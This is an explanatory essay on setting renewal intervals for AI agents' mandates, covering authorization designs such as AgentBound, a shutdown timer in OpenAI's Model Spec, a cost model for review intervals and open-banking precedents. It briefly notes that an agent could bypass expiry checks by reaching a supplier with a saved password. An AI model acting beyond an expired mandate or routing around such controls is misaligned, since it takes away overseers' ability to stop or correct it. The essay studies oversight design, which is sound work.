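# How often an AI agent's mandate should come up for renewal

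## What it means for an AI agent's mandate to expire and be renewed

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running other software, sending messages or spending money. Many of the jobs people give to agents have a clear end, such as booking a flight, but others, such as keeping a company's stockroom supplied, can go on indefinitely. Every working day for months, a restocking agent reads the stock levels, compares suppliers' prices, places orders and pays for them. Because the work has no natural end, the company has to decide when the agent should stop. A simple way to do this is to let the agent's authority run out on a set date unless somebody extends it. The company then has to decide how far away that date should be.

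An agent's *mandate* is the authority the company gives it, which consists of a goal (keep the stockroom filled) and limits on what the agent may do, what it may spend and how long it may go on. The *principal* is the person or organisation that gives the mandate and can renew, change or end it. Here that is the company, acting through its operations manager. *Renewal* is the principal's decision to continue the mandate for another period, with or without changes, and the *renewal interval* is the stretch between one renewal and the next. Most people would measure the interval in weeks or months, but a company could also measure it in activity, such as money spent. If the interval ends without a renewal, the mandate *lapses* and the agent may not place another order.

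The company can also revoke the mandate at any time before it expires, and it should keep that power whatever interval it picks. But someone has to notice a reason to revoke. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources on how software decides what an agent may do, lists typical triggers: the task is complete, a credential has leaked, the agent's calls look abnormal, or someone has changed the underlying model or its instructions. Expiry covers the cases where one of these things, or something less dramatic, happened and nobody noticed.

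### Approving an action, refreshing a credential, renewing a mandate

A lot of activity around an agent can be mistaken for renewal of its mandate. The most visible kind is the *permission prompt*, a request to approve one action. For example, the agent asks to order 400 boxes of gloves at a certain price, and the manager clicks yes or no. Surapani and colleagues sensibly advise that such a prompt show the operation and its details, the data involved, the content that led the agent to propose it, the authority it would be using, and options to narrow or edit the action as well as refuse it. But each prompt concerns only one order. A manager could answer every prompt carefully for a year without considering whether the company still wants an agent buying from this list of suppliers, or whether the stock targets entered last January still make sense.

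Technical credentials also expire, so renewing them can be mistaken for renewing the mandate. To place an order, the agent's software presents a token, a piece of data that specifies to the supplier's system what the holder may do. Tokens commonly carry an expiry time, and when one runs out, software can request another without involving a person. Engineers have good reasons to keep tokens short-lived, chiefly that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Surapani and colleagues judge that the strongest arrangement combines a stable record of the agent's identity with narrow authority that expires quickly. But an agent whose token refreshes every hour will receive 8,760 tokens in a year, and none of them is evidence that a person reconsidered its mandate.

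Tokens also carry too little information to stand in for a mandate. A typical permission in OAuth, the standard that lets one program act for a user in another, covers an action such as reading files or sending email. As Surapani and colleagues point out, it omits the purpose of the task, the permitted recipients and any rule that the permission ends when the task does. The nearest technical counterpart to a mandate is what they call an authorization envelope, a structured record that limits the agent's operations, the objects and recipients involved, the time window, and how far the agent may pass on its authority. A user who tells an agent to triage some tickets has given it a goal but no envelope, so the model guesses the limits.

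One proposed design, AgentBound, separates the layers clearly enough to illustrate the whole subject. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) describe it in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* as a system that sits between an agent and the services it uses. They observe that ordinary authorization assumes a person is present when work begins, whereas a periodic agent starts on its own, possibly after its owner's policies have changed. AgentBound addresses this problem at two levels.

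The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which names the agent, the widest scope it may ever have, the schedule on which it runs, and a hard expiry date. The standing delegation only lets the system create a *task delegation* at the start of each run; it cannot be used to place an order. Each task delegation has its own identifier, a scope within the standing delegation's, and a short life. Before creating one, the system fetches the current version of the owner's "constitution", a signed set of rules about how the agent should behave, and ties the task delegation to that version. If the owner changes the rules on Tuesday, Wednesday's run follows the new rules without anyone having to reauthorise the agent.

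In AgentBound, permission prompts come from a check on each proposed action. The system checks the action against the delegation, the constitution and a description of what the action does on the receiving site, then applies the strictest of the three verdicts. In Kaul and colleagues' sample record, an advertising agent proposes to launch a campaign. The delegation permits the launch but the constitution calls for review, so a human must approve it first.

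In this design, the buying agent gets a permission each morning that expires by evening, and its manager is occasionally asked about an unusually large order. The standing delegation expires on 30 June. If nobody renews it, the system has no basis for issuing a new permission on the morning of 1 July, and the agent stays idle. Only the decision about the 30 June expiry counts as renewal here, because it is the only step at which anybody has to ask whether the agent should keep buying at all.

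Kaul and colleagues count "policy freshness" among the benefits of the automatic update. The benefit is real but easy to overrate, because the system can only fetch the newest rules the owner has written. If the owner has not thought about the agent since January, it is still following January's rules. The hard expiry date, which the owner has to set, is meant to make the owner reconsider them. Kaul and colleagues have so far published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results. They acknowledge that the design depends on every action passing through their system. An agent that can reach a supplier another way, such as with a saved password, could keep ordering in July.

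### A timer without a length

One large AI developer has written expiry into the rules for its own models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the company's public description of how its models should behave, and the version of 27 October 2025 contains a section on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI placed the section at "root" level, which means that neither developers nor users can override it. (The company added that its production models did not yet fully reflect the document, so this is a statement of aims.)

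Confirming every step of a complex task would often be impractical, so the agent must sometimes act alone, but only within a scope that it and the user both understand. This scope is a mandate in almost every respect. It sets out which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (time, money, access to data), and when the agent must pause and ask. OpenAI suggests keeping it as a structured record with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on particular tools, and free-text details. The agent must ask for a wider scope before going beyond the current one, even when doing so looks good for the user.

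Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. Because the rule requires a new scope rather than a click to extend the old one, the natural reading is that someone should review the terms at the end of each period.

OpenAI gives the example of a business trip. A user asks for flights from San Francisco to London for 15 to 18 March, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, all booked through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant states the scope as it understands it, including a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for completing all the reservations, and asks whether to go ahead.

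Twenty-four hours is easy to choose for a trip because the task has an end, and the time limit only has to leave enough time to reach it. The buying agent's task has no such end, and the section gives no rule for how long the timer should be. A latest time of tomorrow evening would satisfy the wording, and so would one ten years away. The broader advice on drafting a good scope doesn't settle the length either. OpenAI wants the scope to minimise breadth and access, which favours a short period, but also to prevent unnecessary interactions with the user, which favours a long one. It also warns against scopes so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions repeatedly, since people may then get into the habit of confirming everything. That warning is about permission prompts, and whether people also come to renew whole mandates by habit is a separate question with its own evidence.

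The timer comes from the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised at least twice since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026, mostly about teenagers, false premises and outdated guidance. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which reorganised the whole text around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

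Two of the changes he reports bear on mandates. OpenAI moved the principle of controlling side effects from root level down to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. It also added a section under which the model must actively support oversight, correction and attempts to shut it down. Supporting a shutdown helps a principal who has decided to stop the agent, but not one who has forgotten that it is running, which is the situation a timer addresses. Anyone relying on the timer should cite it as a rule of the October 2025 version and check the current text before treating it as OpenAI's present policy.

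### When nobody answers

What happens when no one answers a request for renewal is at least as important as the length of the interval. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the agent stops. A company could just as easily let the mandate renew unless someone objects, as with a magazine subscription.

Suppose the operations manager leaves in April and the June renewal request goes to a mailbox that nobody reads. If the mandate lapses when nobody replies, the agent stops at the end of June. Some time in July a technician complains that there are no gloves, and the company discovers that no one has been in charge of its buying agent since spring. This is embarrassing but probably costs the company little. If the mandate instead continues by default, the shelves stay full, but the agent goes on spending under limits chosen by somebody who no longer works there. The company may find out at the annual audit,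 or not at all.

The default also determines whether the interval limits how long an agent can run without a human decision. If the mandate ends when nobody responds, a three-month interval guarantees that the agent never runs for more than three months without a human decision. If the mandate is extended instead, the interval only sets how often a reminder goes out, and the agent can run indefinitely without anyone making a decision. Most arguments for a longer or shorter interval make sense only if a missed renewal has consequences.

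Letting a mandate lapse can do real harm, though, and a shortage of gloves that a company can tolerate might not be tolerable in a hospital. An agent can also stop at a bad moment, with an order placed and the payment not yet sent. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem with credentials, which may expire in the middle of a workflow and force someone to reauthorise without reconsidering what the authority was for. The prospect of disruption also puts pressure on whoever renews the mandate. A manager who finds the request on the last afternoon, with the shelves nearly bare, has a strong reason to approve it before reading it.

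Ordinary planning can handle much of this. The company can send the request two weeks early, name a second person to answer it, and let the agent finish open orders while starting no new ones. In the 2025 text, OpenAI asked its models to prepare for abrupt shutdown before any irreversible step, for example by backing up the current state and writing down how to reverse what they have done. Surapani and colleagues recommend treating an agent's identity as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that withdrawing authority doesn't mean deleting the agent and its records. The company could then suspend a buying agent whose mandate has lapsed and reactivate it, with its history intact, if the renewal comes late.

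A lapse also has to apply to everything the agent has started. If the agent has signed the company up for a weekly delivery, the deliveries will continue after the mandate ends. OpenAI's rule covers part of this problem. An agent that hands work to sub-agents or third parties must make sure they operate under the same scope and respect later changes, including requests to stop.

An instruction to stop work on a certain date is effective only if the model follows it. Surapani and colleagues argue that training a model to respect its limits is useful but makes compliance only probable, so the decisive check should sit outside the model. In AgentBound, the agent stops receiving permissions when its mandate expires, which is better for a company that worries about an agent misreading its instructions.

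### Stale authority and fatigue

So in most cases a mandate should end unless someone renews it, but when it should end remains open. Two dangers matter in choosing the date. Surapani and colleagues call the first *authorization decay*, in which authority that was valid when granted becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as the work goes on. The task may be finished, the user may have changed the instructions, the thing the agent is working on may have become more sensitive, or bad information may have entered the agent's context. For the buying agent, the causes could be as ordinary as the company closing a floor and needing half the supplies, or signing a contract with a different wholesaler without anyone telling the agent. The agent's orders would then be wrong even though each was still within its limits.

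Expiring tokens fix only part of this, since a token can remain valid after its task is over. Surapani and colleagues would have systems also track, among other things, how long the task should last, when someone last approved it, how many times the agent has acted, and whether anyone has revoked the authority. A call that was fine as the first step of a task may be wrong as the fiftieth. They also warn that an agent's reach can grow while its mandate stays the same. An agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments because someone added a tool, with no new code deployed. They think such additions should require fresh approval. Similarly, a buying agent can become able to borrow if a supplier's ordering system starts offering credit.

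According to Surapani and colleagues, on the other hand, people who are asked to reauthorise too often tire of it and begin to hand out broad "remember my approval" grants. Frequent requests can therefore produce the stale authority they were meant to prevent. For example, a manager worn down by weekly requests may tick a box that approves everything until further notice. Surapani and colleagues conclude that designers must calibrate how often they ask, but they give no figures for what is too often or too rarely.

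There are four main ways to set the renewal interval. A company can renew on a fixed schedule, such as every month or quarter, whatever the agent has been doing. It can set the interval by risk, short for an agent that could do serious damage and long for one that could not. It can base renewal on the consequences of the agent's actions instead of on time, so that a buying agent's mandate comes up after it has spent a certain amount, whether that takes a week or half a year. Or it can keep the interval shorter than the time in which the agent's actions can be undone, so that suppliers will still accept returns when a manager reviews the agent's purchases.

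## The trade-off behind any renewal interval

Each of these ways of setting the interval is a trade-off between the time people spend on renewals and the risk that a problem goes unnoticed between them. A simple model can illustrate this trade-off. No company should take its renewal date straight from the model, but it helps show what supporters of the four answers disagree about.

A *deviation* is a course of action the principal would stop if they saw it. Sometimes the agent has made a mistake, such as reading a case of ten boxes as a single box and ordering ten times too many. Sometimes the mandate is out of date, for example because the company has closed a floor.

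### Building the model

Suppose each review of the mandate costs c, deviations begin at random at an average rate of r per day, and each deviation costs h per day until somebody finds it. Suppose also that every review finds all ongoing deviations and the company stops them at once. The company has to choose T, the number of days between renewals.

Reviews cost c every T days, which is c/T per day. A deviation is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so on average it begins halfway through, lasts T/2 days and costs hT/2. Since r of them begin per day, the company loses rhT/2 per day. Adding the two gives:

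daily cost = c/T + rhT/2

The first term shrinks as the interval gets longer and the second grows. Their sum is lowest where a slightly longer interval would save exactly as much on reviews as it would add in losses, which happens when c/T² = rh/2. Solving for T gives the square-root rule:

T = √(2c/(rh))

At this interval the two terms are equal, so the company spends as much on reviews as it loses to deviations.

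Suppose, using invented numbers, that each review of the buying agent costs $100 of the operations manager's time, that a deviation begins every 50 days on average (r = 0.02 per day), and that each deviation wastes $500 a day. The best interval is then √(200/10), or about 4.5 days, which is much shorter than a quarterly renewal. The daily cost at that interval is about $45.

| Renewal interval | Reviews, per day | Deviations, per day | Total, per day |
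|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $100 | $5 | $105 |
| 4.5 days | $22 | $22 | $45 |
| 7 days | $14 | $35 | $49 |
| 30 days | $3 | $150 | $153 |
| 90 days | $1 | $450 | $451 |

(Amounts are rounded to the dollar.)

### The cost of a wrong interval

Renewing weekly instead of every 4.5 days costs the company only $4 or $5 more a day, because the total cost changes little near the ideal interval. At that interval, the company spends equal amounts on reviews and deviations. If the interval is k times too long, review costs fall to 1/k of that amount and deviation costs rise to k times it, so the total is (k + 1/k)/2 times the minimum. An interval that is k times too short costs the same. An interval that is wrong by a factor of two therefore costs 1.25 times the minimum, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten costs about five times the minimum.

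The square root also reduces the effect of bad estimates. If the company thinks deviations are four times rarer than they are, its interval will be only twice as long as it should be, and it will pay 25% more than necessary. An estimate has to be wrong by a factor of 100 before the interval is wrong by a factor of ten.

Higher stakes shorten the best interval less than many people would expect, for the same reason. If a second agent's deviations cost $50,000 a day, a hundred times as much as the first's, the best interval shrinks only tenfold, to about 11 hours. Reviewing ten times as often already cuts the length of each deviation to a tenth, and reviewing even more often would cost more than it saved. The second agent is still expensive to run safely, at a minimum of about $447 a day, half of it for reviews.

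### When harm compounds

So far each day of a deviation has cost the same as the day before. That may be too kind. If the buying agent estimates demand from its own past orders, one over-order leads to a bigger one, and the harm gathers pace. A simple way to represent this is to let a deviation's total harm be g times the square of its length in days. The average squared length of a deviation that begins at a random point in the interval is T²/3, so:

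daily cost = c/T + rgT²/3

This is lowest when T³ = 3c/(2rg), a cube root in place of a square root.

If g is $100, a deviation that lasts five days costs $2,500, the same as before, but a ten-day one costs $10,000 instead of $5,000. The best interval barely changes, from 4.5 days to 4.2, but monthly renewal now costs $603 a day, against $153 when harm was steady. An interval ten times too long costs 33 times the minimum, while one ten times too short costs less than seven times the minimum. A company that suspects its agent's mistakes compound, and is unsure of its numbers, should therefore choose a shorter interval than its estimates suggest. Higher stakes still affect the best interval even less than before, since making g a hundred times larger shortens it by a factor of only 4.6.

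Compounding matters more in a related model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), where the company chooses what share of an agent's actions to review. If every unreviewed action does the same expected harm, the company should review everything when that harm exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. Reviewing only some actions can be best only if errors spread through later unreviewed actions. A renewal interval, by contrast, has a best intermediate length even when daily harm is steady, because a longer interval lets more deviations begin before the next review and lets each one last longer.

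### Where the rule comes from

Engineers worked out the square-root rule decades before anyone had an AI agent to supervise, and they reached it from two different problems.

One was equipment that can fail without anyone knowing, such as a hospital's standby generator or a missile in storage. Kamins (1960), in the RAND Corporation report *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, looked for the interval between checks that gave the military the most readiness for its money. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan soon produced the version that later writers built on, in which each check has a cost, as does each unit of time between a failure and its discovery, and the best schedule minimises the expected total. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Toshio Nakagawa's textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, gives the square-root rule in the form used here. Nakagawa also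 gives an exact equation for a machine that can have only one fault at a time. With the buying agent's numbers and free repairs, the exact equation gives an interval of 4.6 days, compared with 4.5 from the square-root rule.

Nakagawa notes that this square-root formula has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock, with the cost of placing an order in place of the cost of a check.

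The other problem was how often a long computation should save its state, so that a crash does not force it to start over. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, complained that operators relied on rules of thumb "with no substantial justification". He added the time spent saving to the time spent repeating lost work, and found that the total was lowest when the interval was the square root of twice the saving time multiplied by the mean time between failures. On an IBM computer he knew, a save took 15 seconds and a job failed about every 14.7 hours, so the best interval was 21 minutes. Engineers have used the rule for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

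Young could assume that operators notice a crash as soon as it happens. *Scheduling Checks and Saves* drops that assumption and covers failures that only an explicit test will find. A buying agent's deviations are more like these failures, because the deliveries still arrive on time but are the wrong ones. The generator in the hospital basement is therefore a better precedent for renewal than the crashing computer, though both lead to the same formula.

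Both lines of work also show that precision matters little. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refines Young's rule for cases where saving takes a large part of the time between failures. Its simplest formula, equivalent to Young's, missed the best interval by up to 34% but lengthened the total run by at most 4.4%. That penalty looks smaller because the total includes the useful computing. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) compares four ways of scheduling inspections on a numerical example. The methods put the first check anywhere from 114 to 131 time units after the start, but their expected costs were within half a percent of each other. Kaio and Osaki advised using whichever method was handy.

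Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, have since derived a version for agents built on language models. Their agent works through a chain of steps with a check every k steps, and if a check fails, it redoes the whole segment. A crashed computer loses only half a segment on average, so the factor of 2 disappears for the agent. The best k is roughly √(c/ε), where c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and ε is the chance of an error at each step.

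They tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic, where it made an error on about 5% of steps. When a check cost as much as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the cheapest of the intervals they tried was 4, 8 or 16 steps, as they had forecast. So a sixteenfold rise in the price of checking lengthened the interval fourfold. This is good evidence that the arithmetic survives contact with a real model's mistakes. It is much weaker evidence about managers, because the check was a program that caught every error, and the researchers set its price themselves. (*When Should Users Check?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the confirmation of an agent's individual steps.)

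### What the model leaves out

In the model, each review costs $100 however much has happened since the last one. In practice, part of the cost grows with the number of orders to read, and that part should not affect the interval, since reading 50 orders takes about as long in five sittings as in one. Only the fixed part belongs in the formula, such as the time the manager needs to pull up the records and remember what the agent is for. If that accounts for $25 of the $100, the best interval falls to about 2.2 days. Zhao and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the cost of a check is purely proportional to the work checked, the agent's work should be checked after every step. A company that wants to renew often without spending more should therefore start by reducing the fixed cost.

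Reviews can also take more work over time. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, consider an agent that builds up a single product, such as a report, which the reviewer must reread from the start each time. They prove that, for a given number of reviews, the spacing should be almost even if reviewing takes almost no effort, and the gaps should never shrink if each review takes more effort than the one before. They tested the idea with language models playing both the agent and the human reviewer. On web pages built in ten steps, reviews after steps 1, 3 and 6 led to an average quality score of 7.7 out of 10, against 7.6 for reviews after steps 2, 5 and 8. That difference is within the noise, but the earlier schedule needed a third less reviewing by their measure. This argument for growing gaps applies only weakly to a buying agent, because the operations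 manager doesn't have to reread January's orders in June. A separate reason to review a new agent often is that the company knows least about it at the start.

The deviation rate is unlikely to stay constant either. Young assumed for convenience that computer failures were random, but remarked that they tend to cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, found similar clustering in logs of AI coding agents and in runs of a benchmark for agents. Statistical models that used past incidents predicted new ones better than models that didn't. If buying agents behave the same way, a manager who has just found one deviation should bring the next renewal forward, even if the long-run average rate would justify a longer interval.

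A more basic difficulty is that the company doesn't know the rate. Suppose the agent has run for 100 days and careful reviews have found nothing. By the usual 95% standard, that rules out only rates above about 0.03 per day. The true rate could be 0.03, for which the best interval is 3.7 days, or 0.001, for which it is 20 days. Because the curve is flat, an interval of eight or nine days would cost at most about 40% more than the best one anywhere in that range. Keller's more formal treatment, *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974), includes a schedule that limits the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown. Neither method helps much with h, because a company may not know how much its agent's worst mistake would cost until it happens.

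The model also assumes that every review catches every deviation. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* relaxes this assumption for equipment. The model further assumes that the harm stops as soon as somebody finds the deviation, but the company may be unable to reverse what the agent has done.

### What the four answers disagree about

A supporter of the fixed calendar can point to the flat curve. If nobody knows r to within a factor of four, and an interval that is off by a factor of two raises the total cost by only 25%, then calculating a separate interval for every agent gains little. A date that people remember and keep may gain more. In the model's terms, the supporter is claiming that r and h are too uncertain, or too similar across agents, to be worth using.

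Someone who sets intervals by risk has to believe that agents differ in r and h by much more than the company's uncertainty about either. Such differences might matter, because weekly renewal is nearly ideal for the buying agent, but for the agent that can lose $50,000 a day it costs almost eight times the minimum.

In the model, deviations begin and do harm at the same rate every day, but a buying agent may place three orders one week and 300 the next. If both the chance of a deviation and the harm it does rise and fall with the agent's activity, it is better to measure the renewal interval by consequences, such as money spent or orders placed, than by days. The same formula then works with T in dollars.

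Some argue that the interval should fit inside the *undo window*, the time during which the company can still reverse an action at acceptable cost. They reject the idea that harm builds up smoothly. If a supplier accepts returns for 14 days, a mistaken order costs little on day 13 and its full price on day 15. For such an order the return deadline matters more than c, r or h, and a formula in which every day of delay adds the same amount of harm cannot account for it.

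## The case for a fixed calendar

The simplest rule is to renew the mandate on fixed dates. A company might renew its buying agent's mandate on the first Monday of every month, whether the agent has placed three orders since the last renewal or three hundred. Nothing the agent does affects the date, which is sometimes a weakness but also the source of most of the calendar's advantages.

### Why a date is hard to evade

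A company can choose a fixed renewal date without estimating its agent's risk. To set intervals by risk, it has to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes and how much damage each one does, and it has little evidence for either when the agent is new.

A fixed renewal date, such as 1 June, is also harder to put off, because it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies a purchase. Suppose the mandate instead came up for renewal whenever the agent's risk rating rose. Much of the information behind that rating would come from the agent's own records, such as how it classified each purchase. A busy manager could easily decide, in good faith, that a new supplier was much like the old one and leave the rating unchanged, which would delay the renewal.

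A manager who knows when a review is due can reserve time for it. Someone responsible for a dozen agents can set aside one afternoon a month and review them together, which also avoids repeating some of the work that every review requires.

With a fixed calendar, an auditor can check compliance by comparing the day a renewal was due with the day somebody signed it. Under a risk-based rule, the auditor would have to redo the risk assessment to know whether a renewal was late. Kaul and colleagues designed AgentBound, which checks each action an agent proposes before it goes ahead, to produce a signed receipt for every action, tied to the delegation and the version of the owner's rules in force at the time. An auditor could use these receipts to see whether any order went through under an expired mandate. However, neither a receipt nor a signature shows that the manager read anything before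 renewing.

Regular reviews can also reveal changes too slow to set off an alarm. Suppose a supplier raises its prices by 1% a month, and the company's software flags any order that costs at least 5% more than the previous one. The software never flags anything, but after a year the company is paying almost 13% more. A manager who compares this month's prices with those in the original mandate will notice the increase.

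If only spending or a higher risk rating can trigger a renewal, nobody will review an agent that is no longer active. A buying agent that has been idle since March spends no money and prompts no complaints, but it may still hold the company's payment details.

A fixed date has drawbacks. Anyone who knows when the review will happen can tidy up beforehand, so the manager should read the records for the whole period, not just check how things look on the day. And if reviews are quarterly and the agent places 300 orders in the first week of a quarter, nobody reviews them for nearly three months.

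### What a shared calendar costs

One calendar can serve a group of similar agents well because the total cost changes little near the ideal interval. For agents whose deviations cost between $250 and $1,000 a day, with the buying agent's figures for everything else, the ideal intervals range from 6.3 days down to 3.2. If the company renews them all weekly, the agent with the lowest stakes costs less than 1% more than its minimum, and the one with the highest costs 33% more. Working out a separate interval for each might not be worth the effort.

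A fixed calendar does much worse when stakes differ a hundredfold. Renewing every 4.5 days is ideal for the buying agent, but on that schedule an agent whose deviations cost $50,000 a day has a total cost of about $2,260 a day, five times its minimum. Renewing both every 11 hours would suit the second agent, but the buying agent would then cost five times its minimum, with nearly all of the money spent on reviews.

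A compromise interval reduces the loss from putting every agent on one calendar. If the company has ten agents like the buying agent and one with the higher stakes, the best shared interval is about 34 hours. The total cost is then $1,556 a day, compared with $2,705 if the company renewed everything every 4.5 days and $894 if each kind of agent had its own interval. The best shared calendar therefore costs 74% more than separate intervals, the largest percentage gap for any mix of these two kinds of agent. Two calendars would close the gap, but someone would have to decide which agents belonged on each.

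### Ninety days in open banking

European banking rules set a calendar for renewing delegated authority, and regulators have published their arguments about how long the interval should be. Under *open banking*, a customer can let another company read their bank account so that, for example, a budgeting app can show balances from several banks or an accounting service can keep a small firm's books up to date. Once the customer has agreed, the company can keep collecting data for months without the customer doing anything.

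The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires *strong customer authentication* whenever someone views an account online, including through an app. The customer must prove their identity in two separate ways, such as with a password and a code sent to a phone. In 2016 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed standards, concluded that authentication at every access would make these apps commercially unviable, as it recounts in *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2022). The EBA therefore let banks skip the check for balances and recent transactions if the customer authenticated at the first access and at least every 90 days after that. The standards took effect on 14 September 2019.

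The 90 days were only a maximum. Some banks asked customers to authenticate every 90 days, some more often, and others at every access. The apps' operators complained that this discretion gave established banks an opportunity to make rival services less attractive. Whether or not any bank did so deliberately, a fixed interval has the advantage of not leaving the choice to people who may have a stake in it. While a bank might be tempted to choose a short interval, a manager who likes having a buying agent around would probably choose a long one.

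The EBA proposed in October 2021 to make the exemption compulsory for banks when customers use an app, and to lengthen the period to 180 days. It received 1,278 responses. Some respondents wanted to keep 90 days, while others wanted a year, two years or no renewal. The EBA kept to 180 days in its final report of 5 April 2022. The European Commission adopted the change on 3 August and published it on 16 August, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending the RTS as regards the 90 day exemption* (2022). The change has applied since 25 July 2023.

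The EBA described the new 180-day period as a good balance between security and competition, and expected an "insignificant" increase in the risk of fraud. It did not derive the figure from a calculation. In *Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper on the amendment*, one respondent pointed out that the EBA had earlier considered 90 days an appropriate balance, and asked what had changed.

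The main evidence came from trade associations for the companies that run the apps. One told the EBA that its members lost up to 50% of their customers every 90 days, when the bank asked for authentication. A second gave a typical range of 20–40%, and a third gave 13–65%, depending on the business model. The third also reported that almost every customer left when a bank required authentication at every access.

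These numbers came from businesses that wanted a looser rule, and they don't show why the customers left. Several respondents told the EBA that people no longer wanted the apps. Renewal does harm if it drives away people who still want the service, but an expiry date is meant to cut off apps that customers have forgotten can read their accounts.

A longer interval could help show whether customers leave because authenticating is a nuisance or because they have lost interest. If the nuisance is the cause, an app should lose about the same share of its customers at each renewal whether renewals come every 90 days or every 180. At 30% per renewal, it would keep 24% of its customers after a year of 90-day renewals and 49% after a year of 180-day ones. If lost interest is the cause, more customers should leave at each renewal when renewals are further apart, and the yearly loss should hardly change.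 The EBA had to decide before anyone could make this comparison.

The UK had inherited the 90-day rule and changed it differently. *PS21/19* (2021) records that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its consultation in January 2021 and published final rules on 29 November. Customers would no longer have to authenticate with their bank every 90 days. Instead, as the legal blog The Fine Print (2021) reported of the proposal, the app's operator would have to ask customers every 90 days whether they still consented, and disconnect if they did not. Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect* describes this as a simple choice between "yes" and "no". The change took effect on 26 March 2022, although Open Banking, which runs the UK's common standards, noted that operators could wait until 30 September to start asking.

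The FCA had no better evidence about lost customers than the EBA. In its *Regulator Assessment* (2021), it put the one-off cost of the change at about £3.3 million for systems and project work across 746 firms, but said it knew of no data for estimating how many more customers the apps would keep. Only three of the 90 responses on this point opposed ending the 90-day authentication. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA also worried that customers might make financial decisions using old account data after access lapses. The same could happen when an agent that prepares reports stops, because last month's sales figures can look much like this month's. It is easier to notice that a buying agent has stopped, because shelves go empty.

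The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2021), which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, made the best case for keeping a deadline after which access ends unless the customer renews it. It accepted that authenticating every 90 days for every account was too cumbersome for many people, but argued that some friction was desirable. The deadline protects people who have stopped using an app and those who are less comfortable with technology, because access ends if they do nothing. The panel therefore wanted to lengthen the period to six months or a year, with a reminder from the bank every 90 days explaining who was reading the data and how to stop them.

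Some respondents had urged the EBA to do roughly what the UK did, but the EBA replied that the directive required authentication and that only new legislation could remove the requirement. The two systems therefore differ partly because of legal powers, so the difference is weak evidence of which works better.

The 180-day rule still applies in the EU. Member states' ambassadors approved a replacement for the wider payments rules on 22 April 2026 (Agence Europe, *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026), but the new regulation will apply only 21 months after it enters into force, in 2028 at the earliest (HSF Kramer, *The new EU payments rulebook*, 2026). It will also give customers dashboards where they can see, withdraw or restore access (Arthur Cox, *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*), but these will help only customers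 who think to check them.

The UK's arrangement could change sooner. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026), the UK government confirmed that it would begin revoking the authentication regulations so that the FCA could write rules based on outcomes. It also asked whether the provisions on authentication and consent need updating for AI agents that make payments.

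### What carries over to a mandate

Open banking is weak evidence for any particular renewal interval. The EBA decided that 180 days was safe enough for budgeting apps, which can read balances and recent transactions but can't use that access to spend money. A mistake by one of these apps usually does much less damage than a mistake by a buying agent with a company's payment details, so 180 days may not be safe enough for the agent.

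European authentication also involves a different decision from renewal. Customers who type in a code prove who they are, but don't consider whether the app has behaved well since the last time. The UK's question, whether the customer still wants the service, is closer to renewal, but the customer could answer it without looking at anything the app has done. An operations manager renewing an agent's mandate has to examine the orders, the prices and the limits, which takes far longer than choosing yes or no.

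The practical lessons carry over better to AI agents. Customers with accounts at several banks had a separate 90-day cycle at each, so requests arrived at different times. A company with several agents can avoid this by renewing them all on the same day. One respondent told the EBA that, according to accountants, small-business clients would rather share their bank login than authenticate every 90 days. Agent renewals would likewise weaken a company's controls if a manager started sharing a password to get them done.

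A fixed term can also outlast the purpose of the access. Some respondents pointed out that a lender may need to see an applicant's account only once, to decide whether they can afford a loan, yet the lender's access could continue for the full 180 days. The EBA answered that data protection law already limits what the lender may collect. For an agent, the simpler solution is to end the mandate when the task is done or the date arrives, whichever comes first.

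### The failure of password expiry

Forced password changes are a well-known failure of a calendar rule. For years, many organisations made staff choose a new password every few months, so that anyone who had stolen the old one would lose access. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested whether this worked in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*.

Researchers obtained records of more than 10,000 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required a new password every three months. Each record held four to 15 successive passwords in scrambled form, and the researchers recovered about 60% of the passwords. For about 7,700 accounts, they recovered at least one password that the user later replaced, so they could act as a thief who knew the old password and wanted the new one.

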